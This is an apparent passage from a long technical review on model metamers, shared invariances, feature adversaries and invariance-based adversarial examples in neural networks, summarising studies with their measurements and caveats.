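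When the set contained AlexNet and ResNet50 networks, some with standard training and some trained on Stylized ImageNet, the distortions separated the two designs. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in detailed parts of the picture, and ResNet50 to changes in plain parts. Training on Stylized ImageNet made little difference. When the set instead contained standard and adversarially trained versions, the distortions separated the two kinds of training. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to changes that looked like noise, and most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges.

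This matches the recognition results, where adversarial training helped and Stylized ImageNet did not, and fits the idea that adversarial training forces the search to make visible, structured changes. But the method describes only very small steps around each photograph, and no people took part, so it does not establish that this shift makes metamers recognisable.

### Other networks fail on the metamers too

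As well as testing people, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other networks in the same modality and averaged those networks' accuracy at naming them.

The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50 or from networks trained without labels. They recognised more of the metamers from adversarially trained networks and from LowpassAlexNet's intermediate stages. The hearing networks showed a similar pattern, although metamers from the standard version transferred better than in vision. All the hearing networks used the same simulated ear, which may have given them more shared invariances.

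The other networks' accuracy at recognising metamers also predicted human accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.94 across 219 stages of vision networks and 0.86 across 144 stages of hearing networks. Some of this correlation reflects depth, since early-stage metamers resemble the original and both people and networks recognise them. The correlation is still strong enough that Feather and colleagues suggest using other networks to screen for unrecognisable metamers before recruiting people.

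We can use these failures to work out where the invariances come from. Suppose network A gives a photograph and its metamer the same activations, and network B labels the photograph correctly but not the metamer. B must represent the two differently, so it lacks the invariance that made them match in A. B can still do the task, so the task does not require that invariance. If most other networks also mislabel the metamer, the invariance is a peculiarity of A.

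Feather and colleagues call such invariances idiosyncratic and conclude that they cause much of the mismatch between networks and people. They also argue that adversarial training removes some of these invariances. If training had replaced them with new idiosyncratic ones, other networks would still have failed to recognise the metamers. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, metamers were more recognisable when they matched several networks at once. This is consistent with their account, though matching more activations could also explain the result.

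### Measuring how much two networks share

Researchers often compare networks by how they represent the same ordinary photographs. They commonly use centred kernel alignment (CKA), an index from 0 to 1 that compares the overall geometry of two sets of representations. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) argue that such an index cannot detect shared invariances, because it is not computed on different inputs that one of the networks represents as the same.

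Their alternative is called STIR, for "similarity through inverted representations". It takes a set of images X and searches from random pixels for a set X′ that matches X in network m₁. It then asks how similar X and X′ are in network m₂:

STIR(m₂ | m₁) = S( m₂(X), m₂(X′) ), where m₁(X′) ≈ m₁(X).

S can be any similarity index, and they used CKA. The score depends on the order of the two networks. For example, a network that gave every input the same output would have all of m₁'s invariances, but m₁ would have few of that network's.

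The comparisons are between pairs of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Each row has two STIR scores, one for each order of the two networks.

| Pair of networks | CKA on ordinary images | STIR | Worst-case STIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
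| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 0.054 and 0.070 |

The two standard networks represented ordinary images almost identically but shared far fewer invariances. Different random starting weights were enough to cause this, even with the same design, task and training images. The networks shared fewer invariances in later layers, but with adversarial training the level of sharing stayed high in all layers.

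In the mixed pair, images matched in the standard network and shown to the adversarially trained one scored 0.405. The score was higher in the other direction. This would be expected if the standard network had more invariances that the other lacked.

The worst-case search looks for images that match in m₁ but differ as much as possible in m₂. It brought every score below 0.1, including those of the adversarially trained pair. This is further evidence that adversarial training changes which matches a search usually finds without eliminating the bad ones. Like the adversarial search in the previous section, though, this one can increase the difference in m₂ by making the match in m₁ worse.

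High scores also depended on the networks having the same kind of adversarial training. Across three methods that gave similar accuracy and robustness, most pairs of networks scored only about 0.5. Agreement between networks doesn't prove that they agree with people, since two copies of one network would share every invariance, including any that people lack.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested some researchers' proposal that robust networks trained for the same task become nearly interchangeable. They compared the labels that pairs of networks gave. Agreement rose with robustness on images matched to a photograph in one of the two networks, which suggests that robust networks share more invariances, but it fell on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, so the networks make more mistakes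 on which they can differ. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer and could reduce it by retraining that layer alone.

### Metamers of graph networks

The same method works on networks that do not process images or sounds. A graph neural network takes as input a set of linked nodes, each with a list of features. In Cora, a standard dataset, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations and the features record which words a paper contains. The network classifies each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours.

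In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the graph's links fixed, started from random features and searched for features that produced the same first-layer activations as the originals. They tested six network designs on five datasets. The cosine similarity between the original and new features ranged from 2 to 46 per cent, but 82 to 99.9 per cent of nodes kept their predicted labels. For GCN, a common design, on the Cora dataset, the figures were 11 and 96 per cent.

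To compare networks, they combined the feature similarity s and the share of matching labels m into one score:

sm + (1 − s)(1 − m).

The score is high when similar features get the same labels or dissimilar features get different ones. GCN's score on Cora is about 0.14. Adversarial training, connections that skip layers, and a smoother replacement for ReLU all raised the scores, with adversarial training the most consistent. Wider layers also helped, as one would expect, because a layer with more activations can respond to more independent directions of change.

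Xu and colleagues interpret the low scores as a departure from human intuition, but they did not test people. It is hard to say when a person should see two lists of words from papers as the same, or how similar two lists on the same topic usually are. The results show that these networks treat very different features as the same, but they don't show that people would disagree.

They also tried changing the links instead of the features. For the two designs they tested, the resulting graphs had almost the same structure as the originals, yet only about 80 per cent of the labels matched. They conclude that such metamers do not seem to exist for these networks, but a failed search cannot establish this, and there is a simple counterexample. Six nodes with identical features can be linked in either one ring of six or two separate triangles. Either way, every node has two neighbours identical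 to itself, so a network of this kind computes the same activations for every node at every layer.

Their transfer test differed from the one in vision. They retrained each network on another network's metamers, then tested it on the original data. The accuracies they list are all between about 71 and 78 per cent, compared with 76 to 78 per cent for training on the original features, although they describe the drop for one design as dramatic. Metamers from one graph network evidently keep much of what another needs to learn the task.

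### Newer vision networks

Reznik and colleagues tested four newer or stronger adversarially trained networks, including two transformers. They looked for images to which two networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car", rather than metamers. They searched with an image generator trained on photographs, so the images had recognisable forms instead of looking like static. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels for 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

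Each network agreed with people on between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the images made to test it. The two networks tested on each image always disagreed and participants had to side with one of them, so the four networks had to average 50 per cent however closely they matched people. The scores do show that no network did much better than the others. A network that categorised images as people do would have reached about 86 per cent, and the others would have scored below 50 per cent.

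Each participant's answer matched the majority answer of the others about 86 per cent of the time, so the choices were not just guesses. Participants agreed with the networks only about half the time, even on images that all ten put in the same category.

Another 17 robust networks, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people on 67.3 per cent of judgements on average. Their scores ranged from 60.7 to 73.2 per cent and were not significantly related to robustness, accuracy or size. Reznik and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near natural photographs, and these images lay further away.

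### Could people have private invariances too?

Each person's visual system might also fail to distinguish some inputs that other people's systems distinguish. If researchers could make metamers from one person's brain, perhaps nobody else would recognise them. Idiosyncratic invariances would then be a normal property of recognition systems rather than a fault specific to neural networks.

Feather and colleagues accept that nobody can yet test directly whether people have idiosyncratic invariances too. Their main argument against this possibility is that adversarial training and reduced aliasing substantially reduced those of networks. A recognition system can therefore work with far fewer of them than standard networks have, and other changes might remove more. This does not show how many such invariances people have.

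In an indirect comparison by Reznik and colleagues, two participants agreed with each other on the same images 81.3 per cent of the time on average. The 17 additional networks agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, and pairs of those networks agreed 67.2 per cent of the time. The comparison is reasonably fair because nobody had designed the images to exploit the participants or these networks. It suggests that people resemble one another more than networks resemble people or each other. But an image designed to exploit one person's visual system might still divide people sharply, as images designed for one network divide networks.

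Even if people have some invariances that others don't share, a network that fails the metamer test is still a poor model of recognition in the people tested.

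## Images that look unchanged but are represented as another image

A metamer search looks for any image that produces a given representation. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, also required the image to look like a chosen photograph. They made changes too slight to notice to a photograph of one thing, such as a car, until a network gave it almost the same representation as a photograph of something else, such as a dog. They called the altered image a feature adversary. The car photograph is its source, and the dog photograph is its guide.

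### Matching a representation instead of changing a label

Let I_s be the source, I_g the guide and φ(I) the representation of an image I at the chosen stage. The search looks for the image I that minimises

‖φ(I) − φ(I_g)‖², subject to ‖I − I_s‖_∞ < δ.

A metamer search minimises much the same distance, but Sabour and colleagues add the condition that no pixel may change by more than δ in any colour channel. They usually set δ to 10 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. They found the changes hardly noticeable at that size and could see no trace of the guide in the altered pictures, but this was their own judgement, as the study had no participants.

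An ordinary adversarial example only has to raise a wrong category's score above the others, and a category covers a huge region of representation space. The network could therefore classify the altered car as a dog even if the activations don't resemble those for any real photograph of a dog. A feature adversary at FC7, CaffeNet's penultimate layer, has to bring 4,096 activations close to particular values. The method needs a guide image and a layer but no target label, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. It soon became a standard tool, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists it among the library's methods.

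Sabour and colleagues checked that the two kinds of adversary differ inside the network. Of the FC7 units that were active for the source, the altered picture or both, 39 per cent were active for both with ordinary adversarial examples and 12 per cent with feature adversaries. In the first convolutional layer, the shares were 94 and 78 per cent. So a feature adversary is fairly similar to its source in the early layers but loses most of the resemblance by FC7.

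Sabour and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion method to reconstruct images from the activations of feature adversaries. Reconstructions from lower layers looked more like the source, and those from higher layers looked more like the guide. The change usually began at the layer where the search had matched the adversary's activations to the guide's.

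### How close the match was

The main measure was a ratio of two distances between representations:

d(adversary, guide) / d(source, guide).

A ratio of 1 means the search made no progress, and 0 would be an exact collision. If the ratio is below 0.5, the adversary must be closer to the guide than to the source, because its distance to the guide is less than half the distance between source and guide. At FC7 with δ = 10, the average ratio was 0.12, so a change of at most 4 per cent of the brightness range removed 88 per cent of the distance on average. Even with δ = 5, only 0.1 per cent of more than 20,000 source-guide pairs had a ratio above 0.8.

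Adversaries were usually much closer to their guides than photographs in the guide's category were to their own nearest neighbours. They had also moved well away from their sources. At δ = 10, only 8 per cent were closer to their source than two photographs from the source's category are to each other on average.

Sabour and colleagues then took 100 pairs for each network and compared the three photographs with representations nearest to the adversary's with the three nearest to the guide's. In CaffeNet, the adversary and guide shared all three neighbours in 71 per cent of pairs and at least two in 95 per cent. They shared all three in 87 per cent of pairs for GoogLeNet and 91 per cent for an AlexNet trained to recognise places.

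The search did not use labels, but the networks almost always gave the adversarial image the guide's label. In a test with 100 random pairs of source and guide images, CaffeNet did so in 95 per cent of cases and never gave the adversarial image the source's label. The other networks gave it the guide's label in 97 to 100 per cent of cases.

Sabour and colleagues concluded that a network can be made to confuse almost any image with any other. Their evidence is stronger for the variety of guide images than for the variety of source images, because the 20,000 pairs combined many guides with only 20 sources, five of which they chose by hand. The tests on random pairs used a wider range of sources but were much smaller.

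### Are the copied representations unusual?

Sabour and colleagues checked whether the adversary's activations were unusual in the neighbourhood of the guide, which would mean that its representation was not really like a photograph's. They took 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours as a reference group and compared the adversary with the other five and with more distant neighbours (the 41st to the 50th).

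One test fitted a bell-shaped cloud of probability to the reference group, centred it on the guide, and calculated how probable each representation was under it. A point that stuck out from the surface on which the photographs lie would get a low probability. The other test made no assumption about a surface. It measured directions to the reference points x_i, from the guide g and from the point z under test, and averaged the cosines of the angles between them:

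Ω(z, g) = (1/k) Σ cos(x_i − z, x_i − g),

where k is the number of reference points. From far outside the group, all the reference points lie in roughly the same direction, so Ω is low. It reaches its maximum of 1 when z is at the guide.

In both tests, the adversaries were typical of natural images, at FC7 and at an earlier layer, including when the guides came from outside the training set. Ordinary adversarial examples fitted in much less well with their own nearest neighbours. However, the tests favour feature adversaries to some extent, because the guide itself gets the best score and the search had already brought the adversary very close to it. The tests show that the small remaining difference does not point in a very unnatural direction, which matters for nearest-neighbour defences.

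### A single linear approximation is not enough

One explanation of ordinary adversarial examples, proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, is that networks are too linear. In a linear function, thousands of tiny changes that push an output the same way add up to a large one. Sabour and colleagues tested whether this also explained feature adversaries. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source,

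φ(I_s) + J(I − I_s),

where J is the Jacobian at the source, and searched for pictures that matched the guide under this approximation. These pictures never got closer to the guide than 80 per cent of the original distance. Linearity of this kind therefore does not explain the effect.

One possible reason is that the Jacobian at the source describes a network in which certain units are active, but by the time a picture has nearly the guide's representation, most of the active FC7 units are different ones. The normal search can follow this change because it recalculates its direction at every step, but the linear version cannot. Each short step may still use a direction in which the representation changes rapidly, like those that Salman and colleagues measured in CLIP.

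Later theory that attributes adversarial examples to linearity can be reconciled with this, because it concerns much smaller changes to the input. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that deep ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples, and attributes them to the networks being very close to linear. These examples only need to change the sign of a single output. For random networks whose layers get narrower, *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a change of length about ‖x‖/√d is usually enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where x is the input and d is its number of entries. That is roughly the size of one typical pixel value, however large the picture. With δ = 10, the total length of a change to CaffeNet's input can be about 15 times the full brightness range of a pixel. A linear approximation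 that is good for the smaller change can be useless for one this large.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Training might cause the effect by distorting how a network represents a dog. To test this, Sabour and colleagues ran the search on untrained CaffeNets with random weights. In one version, they drew the weights from the distribution used to initialise CaffeNet before training. In another, they made the random weights orthogonal, so that a layer does not stretch some directions much more than others. The table gives the average distance ratio at δ = 10.

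| Stage of CaffeNet | Trained | Random, orthogonal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2, the second convolutional layer | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Norm2, the normalisation after it | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FC7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

At FC7, the orthogonal network was as easy to manipulate as the trained one. The plain random network was harder to manipulate, but at δ = 25 all three ratios were about 0.05. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the network's structure may be a significant factor.

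The number of activations alone does not explain the differences between stages. Conv2 has more activations (186,624) than the input has numbers (154,587), and Norm2 has far fewer (43,264), yet the ratios in the trained network were the same at both. The third convolutional layer also has more activations than Norm2, but the search got closer to the guide there.

In a random network, the guide's activations don't mean "dog" or anything else, yet the search can still copy them. Being able to copy a representation is therefore weak evidence about what it means to a trained network. If a trained network gives a car the representation of a dog, that doesn't necessarily mean it has learned the wrong concept of a dog, one based on some faint pattern that people ignore. It does show that, for most images, some small changes to the pixels cause large changes at FC7, which is true of a network of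 this design even before training.

Training still matters, both because it leads the classifier to label the copied activations as a dog and because it changes how easy they are to copy. At all three stages, the trained network had a lower ratio than the plain random one it started from, so ordinary training seems to have made the problem worse. Adversarial training has the opposite effect, and Engstrom and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network required much larger changes.

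Sabour and colleagues measured only distance ratios in the random networks, and similar ratios in random and trained networks could have different causes. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) points out that trained networks are not random, so they may not share the properties of random ones.

The type of layer may also matter. FC7 was by far the easiest of the three stages to manipulate in the random networks, and it is fully connected. So is the one layer that made words unrecognisable in Feather and colleagues' random hearing network. However, the tasks and networks are too different for a firm conclusion.

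### Where the search failed

The method did not always work on small or hand-drawn images. With LeNet, an early and much smaller network, it succeeded on some handwritten digits and small photographs, but for others Sabour and colleagues had to raise δ until they could see traces of the guide. The images' small size may be part of the reason. If every value in an image changes by δ, the total length of the change is δ times the square root of the number of values. A handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 values, so at the same δ the largest possible change to it is only a fourteenth as long as the largest possible change to CaffeNet's input.

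The other failure, which size cannot explain, occurred with a CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles. Sabour and colleagues could easily match the guide's category scores, but searches at FC7 often stopped without getting close to the guide's representation. They suggest that the retraining had distorted the representation, so that Euclidean distance at FC7 was no longer a useful measure. Network depth, the area of the image that each unit responds to, and the type of image might also matter, but they left these questions open.

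### Later matching experiments

In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) replaced the slow optimiser with simple gradient steps and tested the method on face recognition. Many face recognition systems compare a face's activations with a stored average for each person, rather than using the network's classifier, and accept a match when the distance is below a threshold. Starting from 12 photographs, Rozsa and colleagues tried to match the stored average of every other person in the 2,622-person dataset. They always succeeded against systems that used distances, with thresholds that would accept one in a thousand impostors who made no special effort. Against the network's own classifier, they succeeded about 98 per cent of the time, and the changes to the pictures were slightly more visible.

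The classifier failed on mostly the same 41 to 45 people, whichever photograph the search began with. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the network was bad at recognising these people. In these cases, a representation close enough to pass as the same person by distance did not produce that person's label. An approximate collision at one stage can therefore fail to produce the same result at the next.

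Newer encoders are no harder to manipulate. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) used models that represent pictures and text in the same space, so the guide could be a caption. In ImageBind, one of these models, photographs and their correct labels had an average cosine similarity of 0.29. When the search could change each pixel value by at most one brightness level, the altered pictures reached a similarity of 0.57 with a randomly chosen label, and ImageBind classified 93 per cent of them under that label. When the search could change each value by up to 16 levels, the similarity rose to 0.96 and ImageBind classified every picture under the chosen label.

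Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, ran a similar search on transformers for medical images. On one set of retinal photographs, graded for diabetic eye disease, the representations of the altered pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the guide's and 0.34 with the source's. The network's accuracy fell from 81 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent, and it gave about three-quarters of the pictures the guide's grade. Allowing changes five times as large made almost no difference.

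Shams and colleagues attribute the pictures that did not get the guide image's label to the classifier. But incomplete matching may be a better explanation, because a similarity of 0.84 is short of a perfect match. The retinal photographs changed by only about two brightness levels on average, but no doctors looked at the results. It would be worth having doctors check them, because healthy and diseased retinas differ in small details and already look alike to most people.

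### Do other networks make the same mistake?

Sabour and colleagues tested each network's feature adversaries on the other networks, which misclassified 54 per cent of them on average, but usually not under the guide's label. So the pixel changes often caused errors in a second network without producing the same collision there.

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* measured more directly how often targeted matches transfer between models. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that each model classified under the chosen label.

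| Model used in the search | ImageBind | OpenCLIP transformer | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCLIP transformer | 100 | – | 1 | 0 |
| AudioCLIP | 0 | 0 | – | 92 |
| OpenCLIP ResNet50 | 0 | 0 | 88 | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

Matches transferred almost perfectly between models with the same design and hardly ever between models with different designs. The models that shared a design were also closely related, since ImageBind builds on a CLIP transformer and AudioCLIP on a CLIP ResNet50. The AudioCLIP in the table is a partly trained version that probably stayed close to CLIP, and no matches transferred to the fully trained version.

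In the last row, a search that matched the caption in both OpenCLIP models at once produced pictures that also worked on ImageBind and AudioCLIP. So some pictures close to ordinary photographs collide in very different networks, but a search on only one network doesn't select for them. Low transfer means that the collisions a search usually finds rarely carry over to other networks, but it doesn't prove that two networks have none in common.

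In most of the recent transfer studies, the search only pushes an image's representation away from its original position, without choosing where it should go. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, did this with 18 large encoders, none of which needed category labels for training. Transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern. It was more likely between models of different sizes with the same kind of training, but was inconsistent even there.

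They also tested retrained copies of three of the encoders on altered pictures. Copies retrained by adjusting all the weights still classified 85 to 92 per cent of the pictures correctly. Those retrained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, classified 10 to 16 per cent correctly, little better than guessing among the ten categories. The sensitive directions evidently depend on the exact weights and can change with further training.

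Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, found that pictures altered for the image encoder of either Qwen-VL or mPLUG-Owl2, two large vision-language models, had little effect on other models. They scored the models' captions against captions written by people. Pictures altered for Qwen-VL's encoder cut Qwen-VL's score to 19.3, but LLaVA-1.5 scored 119.4 on them, compared with 115.5 on unaltered pictures in a separate test.

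Mei and colleagues suggest that large encoders develop specialised features, citing the separate clusters that the encoders' activations form when plotted together. But separate clusters would be likely even if the encoders represented images in equivalent ways, because two networks' activations can be numbered and scaled differently. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) offers a more direct clue. Different encoders give weight to different regions of the same picture, so a change that affects one encoder may fall in a region that has little weight in another.

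Transfer depends heavily on which models are involved. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports high transfer among CLIP-based encoders but limited transfer between groups of encoders, even though all the systems shared a language model. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes changes that disturbed all nine of the CLIP encoders tested. Mei and colleagues also found that changes transferred better when they came from an adversarially trained version of CLIP. The success rate against one other model, ALBEF, rose from 17 to 35 per cent in a test of finding the right caption. This fits the earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks have fewer invariances specific to themselves.

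### Feature adversaries and metamers

A metamer and a feature adversary can both be approximate members of the same equivalence class. Given a photograph of a dog, the search for a metamer might start from noise and end with something like static. The search for a feature adversary might start from a photograph of a car, and its result must still look like the car. The network represents both results much as it represents the dog.

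Feather and colleagues' metamer search could have produced a recognisable dog, but the experimenter's limit on pixel changes rules that out for a feature adversary. A successful feature adversary therefore shows only that a bad match exists near the source image, and that match may be untypical. Unlike metamers, however, feature adversaries can reveal images that look unchanged but that the network represents as another image. The two kinds of mismatch can vary independently, as the two AlexNet variants in the previous section showed.

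The matches may also differ in quality. If the activations of source and guide are about equal in size and hardly overlap, a distance ratio of 0.12 corresponds to an error of about 0.17 on the scale that Feather and colleagues used, or 15 decibels. A good metamer is a noticeably closer match.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, used a third starting point, a blank white picture. Their search changed one colour value at a time and kept the change if it made the picture more similar to a target. The resulting pictures were still white apart from a few coloured dots. For CLIP, the search changed about 0.3 per cent of the values, and CLIP ranked the intended category first out of 1,000 for 94 per cent of the pictures. For DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone, the figure was 86 per cent.

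The target for these pictures was a caption or the average representation of a category, so they are not collisions with a particular photograph. Their average CLIP similarity to the caption was only 0.33, but real photographs of the category scored 0.27, so by this measure the dots matched the caption better than real photographs did. Matching the representation of one specific image was considerably harder.

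The starting point had a large effect here as well. The same search nearly always failed when it began with dense noise, probably because changing a few hundred values makes little difference to a picture already full of random ones. Metamer searches succeed from noise because they can change every pixel at every step. The dotted pictures also rarely transferred to other models. DINOv3 ranked the right category first for only 0.6 per cent of those made for CLIP, and a second version of CLIP did so for 1.1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

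Gupta and colleagues also gradually blended the dotted pictures into real photographs of the same category. The pictures at both ends scored well on similarity to the target, but the score often dropped sharply for mixtures between them. The inputs that an encoder places near "spaniel" may therefore lie in regions far apart in pixel space, and a search that starts in one region may never come near another.

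## Changing what an image shows while the network's output stays the same

A feature adversary looks like its source to people. Other researchers have changed what people see, for example by turning a handwritten 3 into a 5, while keeping the network's output the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named the results invariance-based adversarial examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Let G be the network up to some stage, and o(x) the label that people give an input x. Then x* is such an example for x if

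G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x).

An ordinary adversarial example does the reverse, changing the network's label while what the image shows stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues say the two kinds differ in the choice of reference image. As with feature adversaries, one picture can show both mismatches, depending on which image it is compared with.

If G is only the final label, this definition is too easy to meet. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that an unaltered 8 that a network misreads as a 3 would count as an invariance-based example for every real 3. A match is more informative if it covers all of the network's scores, as Jacobsen and colleagues required, or if the change to the image is small, as Tramèr and colleagues required.

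### Joining one image's scores to the rest of another

Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network, which turns the numbers in an image into an equally long list of other numbers and can also run backwards. Its basic step splits the input into two parts and computes

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + g(x₁).

The function g can be anything, even one that maps different inputs to the same output, because the step leaves x₁ unchanged as y₁, and x₂ can then be recovered as y₂ − g(y₁). A deep network stacks many such steps and varies which part they change.

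The final list, or code, consists of the category scores, z_s, and everything else, z_n. The classifier uses only z_s. On ImageNet, where z_s has 1,000 numbers, the network's error rate was 29.5 per cent, close to VGG19's (28.7) and ResNet18's (30.4) but higher than ResNet50's (24.7).

To make an invariance-based example, the experimenter runs two images forwards, joins the first image's scores to the second image's z_n, and runs the network backwards:

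x* = F⁻¹( z_s(first), z_n(second) ).

For example, take a single step with g(x₁) = x₁², and let y₂ be the score. The input (1, 2) has the score 2 + 1 = 3. The input (2, 1) has the score 5, and the rest of its code is 2. Combining the first input's score, 3, with the rest of the second input's code, 2, gives x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 − 4 = −1. The new input, (2, −1), has the score −1 + 4 = 3, the same as the first input.

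The match is exact, apart from rounding, because every code belongs to exactly one input. Running the network backwards gives that input directly, with no error to reduce step by step. Repeating this with every possible z_n would produce the whole equivalence class of the first image's scores. A joined code may be one that no real image has, so the results need not look natural, but most did, with occasional coloured artefacts.

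The results looked like the second image but had all the same scores as the first. This happened with both photographs and handwritten digits, although Jacobsen and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not run a test with human participants. The network gives different inputs different codes until the classifier discards z_n, so it would pass a metamer test on its full code, just as the input-copying network does.

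Ordinary networks fail similarly. Jacobsen and colleagues used 3,000 steps of gradient descent to change photographs until a standard ResNet's 1,000 scores nearly matched those of another image. This is the feature-adversary method applied to the scores, with no limit on the size of the change. In both experiments, a result that looks like an image but has different scores is also an ordinary adversarial example for that image, so the pictures are evidence of excessive sensitivity as well as excessive invariance.

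### Why training leaves information unused

Jacobsen and colleagues blame much of the problem on cross-entropy, the error that classifiers are usually trained to minimize. It falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct label. Once a few features predict the label well, using others barely lowers the error further.

They describe this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An invertible network loses no information, so for an image x with label y,

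I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

Training increases the first term. The second term is what z_n adds once the scores are known, and it can be zero even if z_n alone identifies the label. This nearly happened with handwritten digits. A separate classifier trained on z_n, the part of the code that the network ignored, had an error rate of 0.34 per cent, compared with 0.39 per cent for the network's own scores.

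Their alternative objective adds an opponent, a second classifier D that tries to read the label from z_n. The network learns to produce the right scores while making D fail:

min over the network, max over D, of [ −log p(y | z_s) + log p_D(y | z_n) ].

Another term pushes the two sections of the code toward statistical independence. Jacobsen and colleagues proved that if z_n contains no information about the label, the scores keep all the label information in the image even when the data change. The proof assumes that the change adds no label information to z_n and that the two sections are no more informative together than separately.

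To test the objective, they gave each training digit a clue, either a single pixel whose position revealed the digit or a background texture matched to the digit. They then removed the pixel or shuffled the textures in the test images. With the clues in place, every network's error rate had been under 1 per cent.

| Network and objective | Errors without the pixel | Errors with shuffled textures |
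|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new objective | 34.7% | 60.0% |

For the same network, the new objective reduced errors by 22 and 14 percentage points. On ordinary digits, swapping in another image's z_n now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. However, the network did not meet the condition in the proof, since a classifier could still identify 72 per cent of the test digits from z_n. Jacobsen and colleagues tested the objective only on digits, so its effect on photographs is unknown. Cross-entropy on labels also cannot be the only cause, because the metamers of networks trained without labels were unrecognisable too.

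### Turning one digit into another with a small change

Some networks have been proven to give the same answer for all images within a certain distance of most test images. Tramèr and colleagues looked for images within that distance that people would label differently from the original. They used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large changes.

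Their automatic method altered digits without using the network under test. To change an 8, for example, it rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits and picked the result most like the 8. One version then copied over only the groups of pixels needed to change the digit, about 26 pixels on average. Another moved every pixel towards the other digit by at most ε, on a scale where the difference between black and white is 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

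Forty people labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A few pixels, automatic | 55% |
| ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The published counts for the first row add up to 107 out of 100, so the 55 per cent may include some digits on which fewer people agreed.

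Tramèr and colleagues then tested the networks on the automatically altered images that people had labelled differently from the originals. An undefended network agreed with people on 80 per cent of the few-pixel images, 33 per cent of those with ε = 0.3 and 51 per cent of those with ε = 0.4. For a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3, the figures were 56, 0 and 16 per cent. The sets were small, with only 21 images at ε = 0.3, but the other four robust networks also did worse than the undefended one on all three.

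The proof for one network guaranteed 87 per cent accuracy on the test set for any change up to ε = 0.4. On all 100 automatic alterations of that size, including the unsuccessful ones, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its label matched people's only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade alterations, its label matched people's 12 per cent of the time, about as often as a random guess would. The proof is correct, but it defines accuracy as matching the original label, even when the alteration has changed the digit.

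### How too large a radius forces mistakes

Suppose each image is a single number, and people see the digit 3 when that number is below 1 and the digit 8 when it is above 1. All the 3s in the dataset are at 0, and all the 8s are at 3. If a network has to withstand changes up to a radius r, it must output "3" from −r to r and "8" from 3 − r to 3 + r.

With r = 0.5, the network can put its boundary at 1 and agree with people everywhere. With r = 1.4, the boundary has to lie between 1.4 and 1.6, so the network must classify everything from 1 to 1.4 as a 3, although people see an 8. Its accuracy and measured robustness on the dataset are still perfect because the dataset has no images near the true boundary.

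A small radius still allows the opposite mistake. With r = 0.5, the network may classify an image at −2 as an 8, because the training goal does not cover that image. A radius large enough to reach −2 would also reach past 1 on the other side, where people see 8s.

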